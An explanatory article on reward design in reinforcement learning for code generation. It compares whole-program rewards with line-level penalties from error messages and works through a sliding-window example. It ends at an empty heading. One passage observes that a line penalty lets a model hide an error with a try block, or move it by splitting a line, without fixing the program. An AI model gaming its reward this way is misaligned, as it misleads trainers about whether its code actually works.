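# Rewarding whole programs or penalising faulty lines in reinforcement learning for code

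## How a code model learns from running its programs

Reinforcement learning for code trains a language model by running the programs it writes and rewarding the ones that work. It comes late in training, once the model has learned from existing text and code to write plausible programs. Tests check the programs automatically, so nobody has to read them. But a test result applies to the whole program, while the mistake may be in a single line. Most training systems give one reward to the whole program. Others try to assign penalties or credit to particular lines, or even to single words and symbols.

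### The training loop

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that starts with a programming problem and a set of tests. The model reads the problem and writes a program one *token* (a short piece of text such as `range` or `+=`) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model, as the rule that assigns these probabilities, is called the *policy*, and one complete program sampled from it is a *rollout*. Because the sampling is random, the same problem yields many different rollouts.

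The training system then runs the program against the tests and turns the result into a number, the *reward*. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the token choices in well-rewarded programs more probable, then repeats the cycle with the updated model. Li and colleagues sampled 16 programs for each of 64 problems before every update and made 768 updates, for a total of nearly 800,000 programs in one training run.

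Running that much unvetted code is risky. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built a sandbox that isolates generated programs from the host machine and the network. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, had to run every test in a separate process because certain crashes in generated code froze their main program.

An *episode* is everything the model writes before it receives a score. When the model gets a single attempt, the episode is one program. *Beyond Binary* (2026) describes a more general arrangement in which the model sees the test results and tries again until a program passes or it runs out of attempts.

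### A nine-line program and two bugs

Consider a task that asks for the largest sum of `k` neighbouring numbers in a list. A correct rollout might be:

```
1  def best_window(nums, k):
2      n = len(nums)
3      total = sum(nums[:k])
4      best = total
5      last = n - k
6      for i in range(last):
7          total += nums[i + k] - nums[i]
8          best = max(best, total)
9      return best
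```

The function adds up the first `k` numbers, then slides this window along one place at a time, adding the number that enters and subtracting the one that leaves. Line 5 sets how many times the window moves. For `[1, 2, 3, 9]` with `k = 2`, it moves twice, the sums are 3, 5 and 12, and the answer is 12. At roughly ten tokens per line, the program is about 90 tokens long.

In the crashing version, line 5 instead reads `last = n`, so the loop runs too long. With the same list, the third pass tries to read `nums[4]`, which does not exist, and Python reports an `IndexError` on line 7. The program crashes whatever numbers the list contains, as long as `k` is at least 1.

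In the silent version, line 5 reads `last = n - k - 1`, so the loop stops one step early and skips the last window. The function returns 5 instead of 12. For `[9, 1, 2, 3]` it correctly returns 10, because the best window comes first. The silent version fails only when the last window has a larger sum than every earlier one, so it passes any set of tests without such a case.

### What a test run reports

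A test run can end in five ways, and they differ a good deal in what they reveal about where the program went wrong.

| Outcome | A version of `best_window` that produces it | Location that comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | Line 6 lacks its colon | The line and position where Python could not read on; nothing has run |
| Runtime error | Line 5 reads `last = n` | Line 7, where the program crashed |
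| Timeout | A `while` loop replaces line 6 and never advances `i` | None |
| Wrong answer | Line 5 reads `last = n - k - 1` | None, only the output 5 beside the expected 12 |
| Pass | The correct version | None |

For a syntax error, Python gives the line number, the offset within the line and the offending text. For a runtime error, it prints a traceback, which lists the lines the program was executing when it crashed. Galindo Salgado, Taskaya and Askar (2021), in *PEP 657*, proposed recording column positions for every compiled instruction, and since version 3.11 Python has marked the exact expression that caused an error. In the crashing version, that expression is `nums[i + k]`.

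This describes the crash more precisely but doesn't point to line 5. Finding the part of a program that is responsible for its failure is called *localisation*, and a traceback only partly achieves it. Which line crashes can even depend on quirks of the language. According to Python's *Built-in Exceptions*, an out-of-range subscript raises an `IndexError`, while an out-of-range slice is silently trimmed. So line 7 can crash on a bad index, but the slice `nums[:k]` on line 3 cannot, however large `k` is.

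Timeouts and wrong answers give even less information about where the fault is. Liu and colleagues treat a timeout, like runaway recursion, as a fault of the whole program, since no single line explains it. A wrong answer comes with no error message. Such outcomes are common. In *StepCoder*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) sorted the failing programs of several models and found that crashes and wrong answers together outnumbered programs that did not compile.

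### Where the problems and tests come from

Five collections of problems turn up again and again in this research.

- APPS has 10,000 problems from coding websites at three levels of difficulty, with about 21 tests each by Liu and colleagues' count.
- APPS+ is a cleaned version of APPS with 7,456 problems, from which Dou and colleagues removed broken tests and unusable solutions; it averages three tests a problem.
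- HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues wrote by hand so that its problems would not already be in the training data, has 164 short Python functions and an average of 7.7 tests for each.
- MBPP has 974 simple Python problems with three tests each, and the usual prompt shows the model those tests.
- LiveCodeBench, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collects contest problems with their release dates, and had about 17 tests a problem at its launch.

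LiveCodeBench dates its problems, so researchers can limit a test to those published after a model's training data ends. Jain and colleagues found that several models did markedly worse on such problems, a sign that older ones were in their training data. They also found models that scored well on HumanEval but poorly on LiveCodeBench, so a gain on HumanEval alone is weak evidence that a model has become better at coding. The number of tests also matters, because with only three per problem the silent version of `best_window` could easily earn full marks.

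Results on these benchmarks usually appear as *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled programs passes all tests. (This *k* has nothing to do with the window length in `best_window`.) Sampling exactly *k* programs gives a noisy figure, so Chen and colleagues generate a larger number *n*, count the *c* that pass, and compute for each problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

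The fraction is the chance that *k* programs drawn from the *n* all fail. If 2 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%. Subtracting the fifth power of the failure rate from 1 gives 67%, which is too low. The score depends heavily on *k*. Chen and colleagues' models solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. A training method can improve one of these figures without changing the other.

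### From a reward to an update

The reward has to become a change in the model's parameters, and the basic rule for this is short. Write $x$ for the problem, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with parameters $\theta$. For one 90-token program the update is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{t=1}^{90} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

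The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make token $y_t$ more probable at that position. $A_t$ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the result was than expected. The update makes the token more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the parameters change in proportion to the advantage's size.

With raw rewards between 0 and 1, the rule would push up the probability of every program the model wrote, though it would push good programs up more than bad ones. Using an advantage removes much of this noise by subtracting an expected reward, or *baseline*, from the raw reward. Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token leaves the expected update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up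 to one, so pushing them all by the same amount cancels out.

The main algorithms differ in where the baseline comes from. PPO (proximal policy optimization) usually trains a *critic*, a second model that predicts the final reward from a partly written program. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.7 after line 4 of `best_window`, but only 0.1 once line 5 reads `last = n`. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction when the model writes that token, so the advantages of the ten tokens in line 5 add up to −0.6. A good critic can therefore do *credit assignment*, which means working out which of many choices caused a result, without an error message.

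PPO also limits the size of each update. It divides a token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the program, and stops pushing the probability up or down once this ratio has moved too far in that direction. With a limit of 20%, if a token had a probability of 0.5 and has a negative advantage, PPO stops pushing its probability down once it falls below 0.4.

Good critics are hard to come by. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, notes that a critic is typically about as large as the policy itself, and that learning to predict accurately at every token is difficult when the reward arrives only at the last one. The paper therefore introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which drops the critic and compares several rollouts for the same problem. The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the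 group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

A group of four attempts at `best_window` might contain two correct programs, one that crashes and one that fails silently. Each program gets a reward of 1 if it passes all tests and 0 otherwise, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. The correct programs get an advantage of +1 and the faulty ones −1. If all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

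GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. *Ockhamareto* (2026), a paper on generating tests, still lists this property as standard. All 90 tokens of the crashing program receive −1, including the 80 or so in correct lines. Those lines also appear in the correct programs, where they receive +1, which is roughly why a shared reward can still work on average.

### Three meanings of granularity

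Many papers propose more fine-grained methods, but they use the term in different ways. Liu and colleagues use "multi-granularity" for a mixture of graded results, test pass rates and penalties on single lines. The "fine-grained optimization" of Dou and colleagues changes which tokens are used to update the model, but not the reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey by Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), uses granularity to mean the level at which the reward is given: token, line, program or a longer series of actions.

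*Feedback detail* is how much information a test run gives the training system. A pass-or-fail result gives the least. Dou and colleagues score a program +1 if it passes, −0.3 if it fails a test, −0.6 if it has a runtime error and −1 if it does not compile. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) uses the same scale. The crashing version scores −0.6 on this scale and the silent one −0.3, whereas pass-or-fail scoring would give both the same score. But a graded score is still one number for the whole program and does not show which line to change. An error message that identifies line 7 is more detailed.

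*Reward placement* is the point in the program at which the reward enters the calculation. This is usually the end, after token 90. A system could instead place a penalty of −0.3 at the end of line 7, after token 70. In reinforcement learning, a token is normally credited with all the reward that comes after it, so before any baseline is subtracted, the penalty counts against all 70 tokens of lines 1 to 7, not just those in line 7. When *DeepSeekMath* scores the steps of a solution separately, it likewise sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards from that point on.

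*Update scope* is which tokens count in the update, and how much. A *mask* leaves chosen tokens out of the sum. Dou and colleagues keep a single reward at the end and mask the tokens that did not run during the tests. If a test of the correct `best_window` uses a window as long as the list, the loop body never runs, so the mask for that test would leave out the 20 tokens in lines 7 and 8.

These choices can be made separately, and in the crashing version they change which lines are penalised. Liu and colleagues' *line penalty* applies a negative reward only to the tokens of the line named in the error message. For the crashing version, those are the ten tokens of line 7, which are correct, so the penalty never reaches the faulty line 5. Without that restriction, the same −0.3 placed at the end of line 7 reaches line 5 and six correct lines.

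## Giving one reward to the whole program

A whole-program reward cannot miss the faulty line, because it reaches every line. The designer chooses only the number.

### Three reward scales

The simplest scale is binary, with 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else, so an empty file scores the same as either faulty version of `best_window`.

The four-value scale that Dou and colleagues use comes from *CodeRL* (2022), an early system for training code models on test results. The scale ranks failures by how far the program got, from −1 for a compile error to −0.3 for a wrong answer. *CodeRL* then subtracts the score of a baseline program, which the model writes by taking the most probable token at every step. Suppose the baseline program crashes, which scores −0.6, and a sampled program has the silent bug, which scores −0.3. The sampled program gets −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, so training makes it more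 probable even though it is wrong. This is deliberate, since it lets the model explore imperfect programs as long as they score higher than the baseline.

Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the four values but considered them too sparse a signal on their own. Their system, PPOCoder, adds two measures of similarity to a reference solution. One is the share of the reference's syntax-tree fragments that the program reproduces, and the other compares how data flows between variables. PPOCoder gives all of these rewards at the last token. It also applies a penalty at every token that grows as the policy drifts from the pretrained model, but this penalty does not measure whether the code works.

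Adding similarity to correctness can give a faulty program a higher reward than a correct one. The silent version differs from the reference by a single subtraction, so it might score 0.9 on each similarity measure, for a total of −0.3 + 1.8 = 1.5. A correct solution written in a very different style might score 0.2 on each, for a total of 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. Masud and colleagues advise against sums in which similarity can make up for failed tests.

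The third scale uses the share of tests passed. Liu and colleagues compute

$$R = -0.3 + 1.3 \times \frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{tests run}}.$$

With two tests, `[1, 2, 3, 9]` and `[9, 1, 2, 3]`, the silent version passes only the second and gets 0.35.

| Version of `best_window` | Binary | *CodeRL* scale | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Silent bug | 0 | −0.3 | 0.35 |
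| Crashing bug | 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Missing colon | 0 | −1 | −0.3 |

The last column depends heavily on the tests. If nine out of ten tests missed the silent bug, the same program would get 0.87. Liu and colleagues add this term to the four-value reward. With two tests, the silent version therefore gets −0.3 from the four-value reward and +0.35 from the added term, which nearly cancel before any baseline is applied.

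### One group of four programs

Suppose GRPO samples four attempts at `best_window`: one correct, one with the crashing bug and two with the silent bug. The binary rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives the correct program +0.75 and each failed program −0.25. (Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into +1.73 and −0.58. The proportions stay the same, so the simpler figures will do here.)

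If the four programs differ only in line 5, the updates to lines 1 to 4 cancel exactly, even though every token of a failed program gets −0.25. Each token in those lines gets +0.75 once and −0.25 three times, which adds up to zero, and the tokens and the text before them are identical in all four programs.

The programs first differ after `last = n`. The crashing version ends the line there, and that choice gets −0.25. The other three continue with a minus sign, which gets 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = +0.25. After `last = n - k`, the correct program ends the line, which gets +0.75, while the silent versions write a second minus sign, which gets −0.5 in total. Comparing whole programs therefore penalises the wrong tokens on line 5 without using an error message, whereas the traceback for the crashing version pointed to line 7.

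Real rollouts seldom match this closely. The running sum might be named `total` in one and `window` in another, while a third uses a `while` loop. After the first difference, every later token follows different text, so the positive and negative updates don't cancel exactly. Even in this closely matched group, lines 6 to 9 of the crashing program get −0.25 with nothing to offset it. Over many samples, though, the misplaced blame averages out.

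### Why the misplaced blame averages out

In the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of his textbook, Lambert notes that many implementations treat the model's entire output as a single action. The probability of a program is the product of its token probabilities, so its log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. Multiplying that sum by one reward gives every token the same reward, which follows from the arithmetic and doesn't assume that all the tokens are equally to blame.

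A toy case shows how the blame sorts itself out. Let the model make just two choices, both even at first. It names the running sum `total` or `window`, and it writes line 5 correctly or wrongly. Only line 5 affects the tests. Each choice has its own parameter, and raising that parameter makes the first option (`total`, or a correct line 5) more probable. For an even choice, the gradient term is +½ if the model picked the first option and −½ if it picked the second. With a baseline of ½, a pass has an advantage of +½ and a failure −½. The four possible programs are equally likely:

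| Name | Line 5 | Advantage | Update to the name | Update to line 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total` | correct | +½ | +¼ | +¼ |
| `total` | wrong | −½ | −¼ | +¼ |
| `window` | correct | +½ | −¼ | +¼ |
| `window` | wrong | −½ | +¼ | +¼ |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | +¼ |

Each program's reward moves line 5 towards the correct version. It also makes the name more or less likely for no good reason, but these changes average out to zero over many programs.

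The same holds for any token that makes no difference to the result. Write $g_t$ for the gradient term of token $t$ and $\pi_\theta(v)$ for the probability of writing token $v$ at that point. If the choice has no effect on the result, the advantage $A$ and $g_t$ are independent given the text so far, and

$$\mathbb{E}[A\,g_t] = \mathbb{E}[A]\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v) = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) = 0,$$

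because the probabilities always add up to one. This covers lines 6 to 9 of the crashing program too. Once line 5 is wrong, whatever the model writes next gets a negative advantage, so on average no option loses ground to another. Correct tokens that do matter come out ahead, because their alternatives fail more often.

So the expected update is right, and the cost is noise. In the toy case, each program moves the name by ¼ in a random direction, which is as large as the useful movement on line 5. If there are $m$ irrelevant choices instead of one, their random movements combine to a typical size of $\sqrt{m}/4$. Averaging over $N$ programs divides this by $\sqrt{N}$, so

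$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{signal}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}.$$

With 89 irrelevant choices and one that matters, the noise from a single program is more than nine times the signal, and it takes an average over 89 programs to make them equal. Programs ten times as long would need about ten times as many samples.

Real training is less noisy than this for two reasons. First, it uses a baseline. Without one, the update to the name would be ±½ after a pass and zero after a failure, which doubles the variance. *CodeRL* gives this reason for its baseline, citing earlier work on database queries in which raw rewards made training unstable. Second, the model is nearly certain of most tokens in a program. The variance of a two-way choice is proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of one option, so a token that the model writes 99% of the time adds about 1/25 as much variance as an even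 choice. The noise therefore depends more on how many uncertain choices a program contains than on its length in tokens.

### When every program in a group fails

More samples reduce noise, but they do not help if every sample gets the same score. The group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 contains useful information but spreads it over too many tokens, which is a credit assignment problem. A group with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 0 contains no useful information, which is a problem of *sparse reward*.

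The two problems often appear together, but their remedies differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes rewards for final results as sparse and says they do not show which step caused success or failure. A better score for failed programs can help training progress, even though all 90 tokens still share that score. Knowing which line failed would help even in a group where many programs pass.

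*Larger groups* are the most direct remedy. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. At a 1% success rate, a group of 8 contains no correct program 92% of the time. A group of 64 takes eight times as much compute and still contains none 53% of the time.

*Easier problems* raise $p$ itself. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps 35% of the time and fifty steps only 0.5% of the time. *h1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason in longer chains, therefore starts with short problems and gradually lengthens them. Getting better at one length raises the success rate at the next, so some attempts already succeed when the longer problems arrive. In a simplified model of such tasks, and provided the gradients do not shrink too fast, *h1* proves that this curriculum needs exponentially fewer samples than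 training on full-length problems from the start. It also proves that the curriculum is equivalent to training at full length with a reward for every step. For `best_window`, a curriculum might start with the sum of the first `k` numbers, then move to all the window sums, and finally to the largest of them.

*Partial credit* lets the model learn from a group in which every program fails. Suppose one of four failed programs crashes and three have the silent bug. On the *CodeRL* scale they get −0.6, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3, so after subtracting the mean the crashing program has −0.225 and the others +0.075. Training now favours the minus sign after `last = n`, which is a step towards the correct line. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which turns these advantages into −1.73 and +0.58, the same sizes as in a group with one pass and three failures. A small gap between two kinds of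 failure can therefore change the model as much as the gap between failing and passing. If all four programs have the silent bug, they tie again and the model learns nothing.

Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, tested partial credit while training a 32-billion-parameter model to write fast programs. Each failed program got a small score for its progress:

- −0.05 if the system found no program in the output
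- 0 if the program did not compile
- 0.05 if it crashed
- 0.10 if it gave a wrong answer.

Every correct program got a reward of at least 0.15, and faster ones got more. The untrained model solved 11.1% of the test tasks. If it had that success rate on every training problem, about 39% of groups of eight programs would contain no correct one. The real share would be higher because difficulty varies.

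The trained model solved 54.6% of the test tasks with the full reward, 39.5% without the partial credit, and 50.0% with a plain binary reward, which also has no partial credit. Removing either of two small bonuses for speed also lowered the result to about 40%. Jing and colleagues trained each version once, with the same random seed, and tested it on 306 tasks, so the 4.6-point difference between the full and binary rewards amounts to 14 tasks. They write that the results cannot show that any one component is necessary. It therefore remains unclear whether partial credit produces more correct programs.

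The case for a finer reward is stronger when the model almost never succeeds. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) trained models on extremely hard mathematics problems. Rewarding only the final result produced no progress, while rewarding partial progress, segment by segment against one reference solution, raised the success rate when the model had more tokens to work with. They also warn that simple ways of rewarding partial progress are often biased and lead to a worse policy. A binary reward avoids this danger because it depends only on what the tests check.

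### Does step-by-step feedback need fewer examples?

*Process supervision* gives feedback on every step, and *outcome supervision* only on the result. In mathematics, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that process supervision produced better reward models. Theorists have since asked whether outcome supervision is inherently harder to learn from or whether the usual algorithms make poor use of it.

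Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, found that outcome supervision is not much harder under certain conditions. They study *offline* learning, in which the learner has a fixed collection of past attempts. Each attempt has $H$ steps and each step earns a hidden reward, but the learner sees only the total. The method is to find the step rewards that best explain the totals, much as one could work out the price of each item from enough shopping receipts. Any algorithm designed for process supervision can then use these estimates. For a given policy, the resulting error in its estimated total reward is at most of the order of

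$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. $C$ measures *coverage*. It is the largest factor by which the policy takes some action in some situation more often than the policy that produced the data. The number of attempts needed therefore grows only as a power of $H$, not exponentially. From this Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

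Their proof assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among those under consideration, and that $C$ is not too large. Two of these assumptions fit code poorly. A program with eight correct lines out of nine does not earn eight ninths of the reward for passing. Assigning the whole result to the last token would preserve the sum, but it would leave no separate step rewards to recover.

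Coverage is a bigger obstacle. In a maze, many routes lead to the same square, so a new policy can learn from old routes that crossed it. For a language model, the situation is all the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. In their analysis of a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering each step at the token level amounts to covering whole sequences. If a new policy makes each of 90 tokens 10% more probable, the whole program becomes about 5,300 times more probable, and $C$ is at least that large.

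Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that when step rewards add up, outcome supervision makes learning less efficient by a factor of $H$, the number of steps, which no algorithm can avoid. For tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, which are much closer to passing a set of tests, an offline learner may need on the order of $2^H$ attempts, even with good coverage. That is about 500 attempts for nine lines and more than $10^{27}$ for 90 tokens.

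This is a worst case for a learner that starts with no idea which steps are right. A pretrained model already writes most lines correctly, and in reinforcement learning it keeps producing new attempts as it improves. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the learner gathers its own data. It gives an algorithm that needs a number of samples that grows only as the cube of $H$, under similar assumptions about coverage and about the functions the learner can represent. But it also constructs a two-step problem that is easy with rewards at each step, while the number of samples needed with outcome supervision grows exponentially with the number of features in the reward.

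The algorithms in these proofs are not PPO or GRPO, so the bounds do not predict how a particular training run will go. They do suggest that finer feedback is most likely to help on long problems where many things must be right and the model rarely succeeds.

### What current code models train on

Masud and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers up to the end of 2025 and found that rewards from running the code still dominate. They recommend giving rewards at the finest level where the feedback is trustworthy, which means one reward for the whole program if only the finished program can be checked. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* also still uses the four-value design, though on small models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

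One reward at the end can work even when the model spends many turns editing files and running commands. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a variant of GRPO to train a 72-billion-parameter model to fix real software issues. The trained model solved about 39% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, twice as many as before reinforcement learning. The paper still lists the late reward as an obstacle to credit assignment.

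At the largest scale, the clearest public account is Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), about a coding model that the company built on Kimi K3, an existing model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The reward for a rollout is

$$R = S - \lambda_e C,$$

where $S$ is 1 if the rollout succeeded and 0 if it did not, $C$ is now its cost, and $\lambda_e$ sets how heavily cost counts at each level of reasoning effort. There is no partial credit in $S$. Cognition also reports that a baseline weighted by the length of the rollouts made training significantly more stable, which fits the argument that noise is the main cost of a shared reward. On Cognition's own coding benchmark, the score rose from 44.2% for Kimi K3 to 50.0%, but the company also expanded its training data, so the gain cannot be credited to the reward alone.

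The formula sets the total for a rollout but not how the update divides it among the tokens. Cognition's short description of Kimi K3's training also leaves this open. It mentions token budgets for each problem and separate expert models for each domain and effort level, which the developers later merged, but not where they apply the reward.

Smaller and larger models may also need different rewards. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of models that carry out long tasks, describes a study of tool-using agents. In that study, smaller models benefited from staged rewards and extra exploration, while larger ones learned faster from simpler, frequent rewards.

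## Penalising the line named in the error message

Unlike a whole-program reward, the line penalty uses the line number in an error message. It comes from RLTF, a system Liu and colleagues built in 2023, which adds the penalty to the four-value reward for the whole program.

### From an error message to a penalty

RLTF works out the extra penalty in four steps:

1. Run the program and read the type of error and the line number from the message.
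2. Sort the error into one of three classes: single-line, whole-program or ignored.
3. Find the tokens to penalise. For a single-line error these are the tokens of the reported line, and for a whole-program error they are all the tokens.
4. Give each of those tokens a penalty of −0.3, scaled up if the penalised span is shorter than the program.

Liu and colleagues defined the classes by hand for Python, which they list as a limitation because another language would need new ones.

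| Class | Errors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Single-line | Index, key, name, type, value, import and division-by-zero errors; input that ends too early; most syntax errors; any error not listed below | Fixing that line will stop the error from recurring |
| Whole-program | Timeouts; runaway recursion; syntax errors in programs cut off at the token limit | The overall logic is at fault, or the program is unfinished |
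| Ignored | Unclosed triple quotes; wrong indentation | Too many possible causes to locate the mistake |

The ignored errors are exempt only from the extra penalty. A program with bad indentation does not compile, so it still gets −1 for the whole program.

These classes depend on the information in the message, which does not always include the location of the mistake. *DebugBench* (2024), a collection of faulty programs for testing how well language models debug, includes a factorial function that calls itself with `n+1` instead of `n-1` and overflows the stack. The message gives no clue to this single-character mistake. For the same bug in Python, RLTF would spread the penalty over the whole program. In another *DebugBench* example, the message correctly identifies the mistake as an unclosed bracket on line 3.

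The scaling in step 4 is

$$\text{penalty per token} = -0.3 \times \frac{T}{L},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the program and $L$ the number in the penalised span. Over the whole span the penalties add up to $-0.3\,T$, as if every token in the program had received −0.3. Without the scaling, a ten-token line in a 90-token program would get −3 in total and would hardly count beside the −54 from a whole-program reward of −0.6.

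As a side effect, the penalty for a line grows with the length of the program. A ten-token line gets −2.7 per token in a 90-token program and −27 per token in a 900-token one, while the whole-program reward is −0.6 per token in both.

The line penalty also has no baseline. RLTF compares the whole-program reward with that of the model's best earlier program for the same problem, but Liu and colleagues left out an equivalent for single lines because they found it hard to define. The line penalty can therefore only lower probabilities.

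### The crashing version of `best_window`

In the crashing version, line 5 reads `last = n` and Python reports an `IndexError` on line 7. Without the baseline and the term for the share of tests passed, the whole-program reward gives every token −0.6. An `IndexError` is a single-line error, so the ten tokens of line 7 each get a further −0.3 × 90/10 = −2.7, for a total of −3.3 each. The faulty line 5 gets only −0.6 per token, the same as the seven other lines. Line 7, which is correct, receives 41% of the total penalty, while line 5 receives 7%.

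If the model put `if i + k < n:` in front of line 7, the program would return the right answer even with `last = n`. In this sense, Liu and colleagues are right that changing the reported line can stop the error. But wrapping the line in a `try` block can also stop it, by hiding the error without fixing the program.

But line 7 also belongs in the correct program. A correct program pushes each of its tokens up by 1, so if both updates affected the model equally, it would take four correct programs to outweigh one crash.

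This misplaced blame is a bias that more samples do not remove, whereas the misplaced blame from a whole-program reward averages out. A whole-program penalty applies to a failed program however the model wrote line 7, so no way of writing that line gains an advantage. The line penalty applies to line 7 only if the program crashes there. If the model splits the line in two, first storing `nums[i]` and then reading `nums[i + k]` on the next line, the crash moves to the second line and the first avoids the penalty, though the program is no better.

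The other faulty versions fare differently:

| Version of `best_window` | Reported line | Extra penalty | Total on each token of the faulty line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing colon on line 6 | 6 | −2.7 on line 6 | −3.7 |
| Endless `while` loop | None | −0.3 on every token | −0.9 |
| Crashing bug on line 5 | 7 | −2.7 on line 7 | −0.6 |
| Silent bug on line 5 | None | None | −0.3 |

For the missing colon, the method does just what its designers intended. For the silent bug it does nothing.

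### How often the reported line is the cause

*Why Stop at One Error?* (2025), a benchmark of faulty data-science programs, labels the *cause line* and the *effect line* separately. In the crashing version, line 5 would be the cause line and line 7 the effect line. How well a line penalty works depends on how often the two are the same. Software engineers have studied versions of this question for years.

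The reported line is most reliable for syntax errors. In *MACER*, Chhatbar, Ahmed and Kar (2020) studied students' C programs in which a single line needed repair, and the compiler reported that line in about 80% of cases. Some misses come from compiler quirks, such as reporting a missing semicolon on the following line. *Targeted Example Generation for Compilation Errors* (2019) gives the same 80% for programs from a university course, and 86% for tools that search for a repair and test it. Even for syntax errors, then, about one in five penalties might fall on the wrong line, though the figure could be quite different for Python programs written by a model.

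For crashes the evidence is less direct. *Leveraging Stack Traces for Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (Pacheco, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared 60 crash reports from Java projects with the developers' later fixes. In two thirds of cases, the stack trace (Java's equivalent of a traceback) included at least one method that the developers changed. In 78%, the trace either included such a method or led to one through further calls. In the rest, the trace was incomplete or listed only code from outside libraries. An older study that the paper cites found a faulty method in just over 47% of traces. These figures count a match anywhere in the trace, and a method can be dozens of lines long, so the exact line at the top of the trace must be right less often.

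*An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (Rezaalipour and Furia, 2023) tested several localisation techniques on 135 real bugs from 13 Python projects. One technique ranks code by how close its function is to the top of the stack trace. Among the bugs that caused a crash, it never ranked the faulty statement first, but it placed the statement in the top five for 16% of them and in the top ten for 37%.

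The zero comes partly from the design of the technique, which ignores the line number and gives every statement in a function the same score, so it is weaker evidence against line penalties than it looks. *FauxPy* (2024), which describes the tool used in the study, notes this limitation. For `best_window`, the technique would rate all nine lines equally suspicious.

Neither study measures how often the exact reported line is at fault in a short program written by a model, though RLTF depends on this. In a short program, fewer lines can separate a mistake from the crash it causes, but even a one-line gap means that the error message names the wrong line. The gap was two lines in `best_window`. It would be one line if line 3 stored the first sum as `totl`, because Python would then report an undefined name on line 4.

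### Why a wrong answer has no line

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, explain the difference between crashes and wrong answers with a standard model from software testing. A mistake causes a visible failure only if the program runs the faulty line, the line produces a wrong value, and that value reaches the output. A crash usually interrupts this sequence early, close to the mistake. A wrong answer appears only at the end, when the test compares it with the expected result, so the traceback points to that comparison, wherever the mistake is.

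In the crashing version, `last` is wrong as soon as line 5 runs, but the loop still completes two correct passes before the crash.

Adnan and Kuhn also quantify the missing information. If nine lines are equally likely to be at fault, identifying the right one takes $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2, bits. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit, but comparing the actual output with the expected output can provide more.

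A line penalty cannot reach wrong answers, which make up a larger share of failures as models improve. Adnan and Kuhn let four models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, repair their own programs up to five times using the error messages. Wrong answers made up 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, 93% on LiveCodeBench and all 40 of those on HumanEval. The repair attempts had already removed many crashes, so the share among first attempts would be lower. When every failed attempt was counted in some earlier runs on BigCodeBench, wrong answers made up 47% of the errors from a 7-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a 32-billion-parameter one. A line penalty would therefore miss roughly half of a stronger model's failures on such tasks.

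### What the penalty added on APPS

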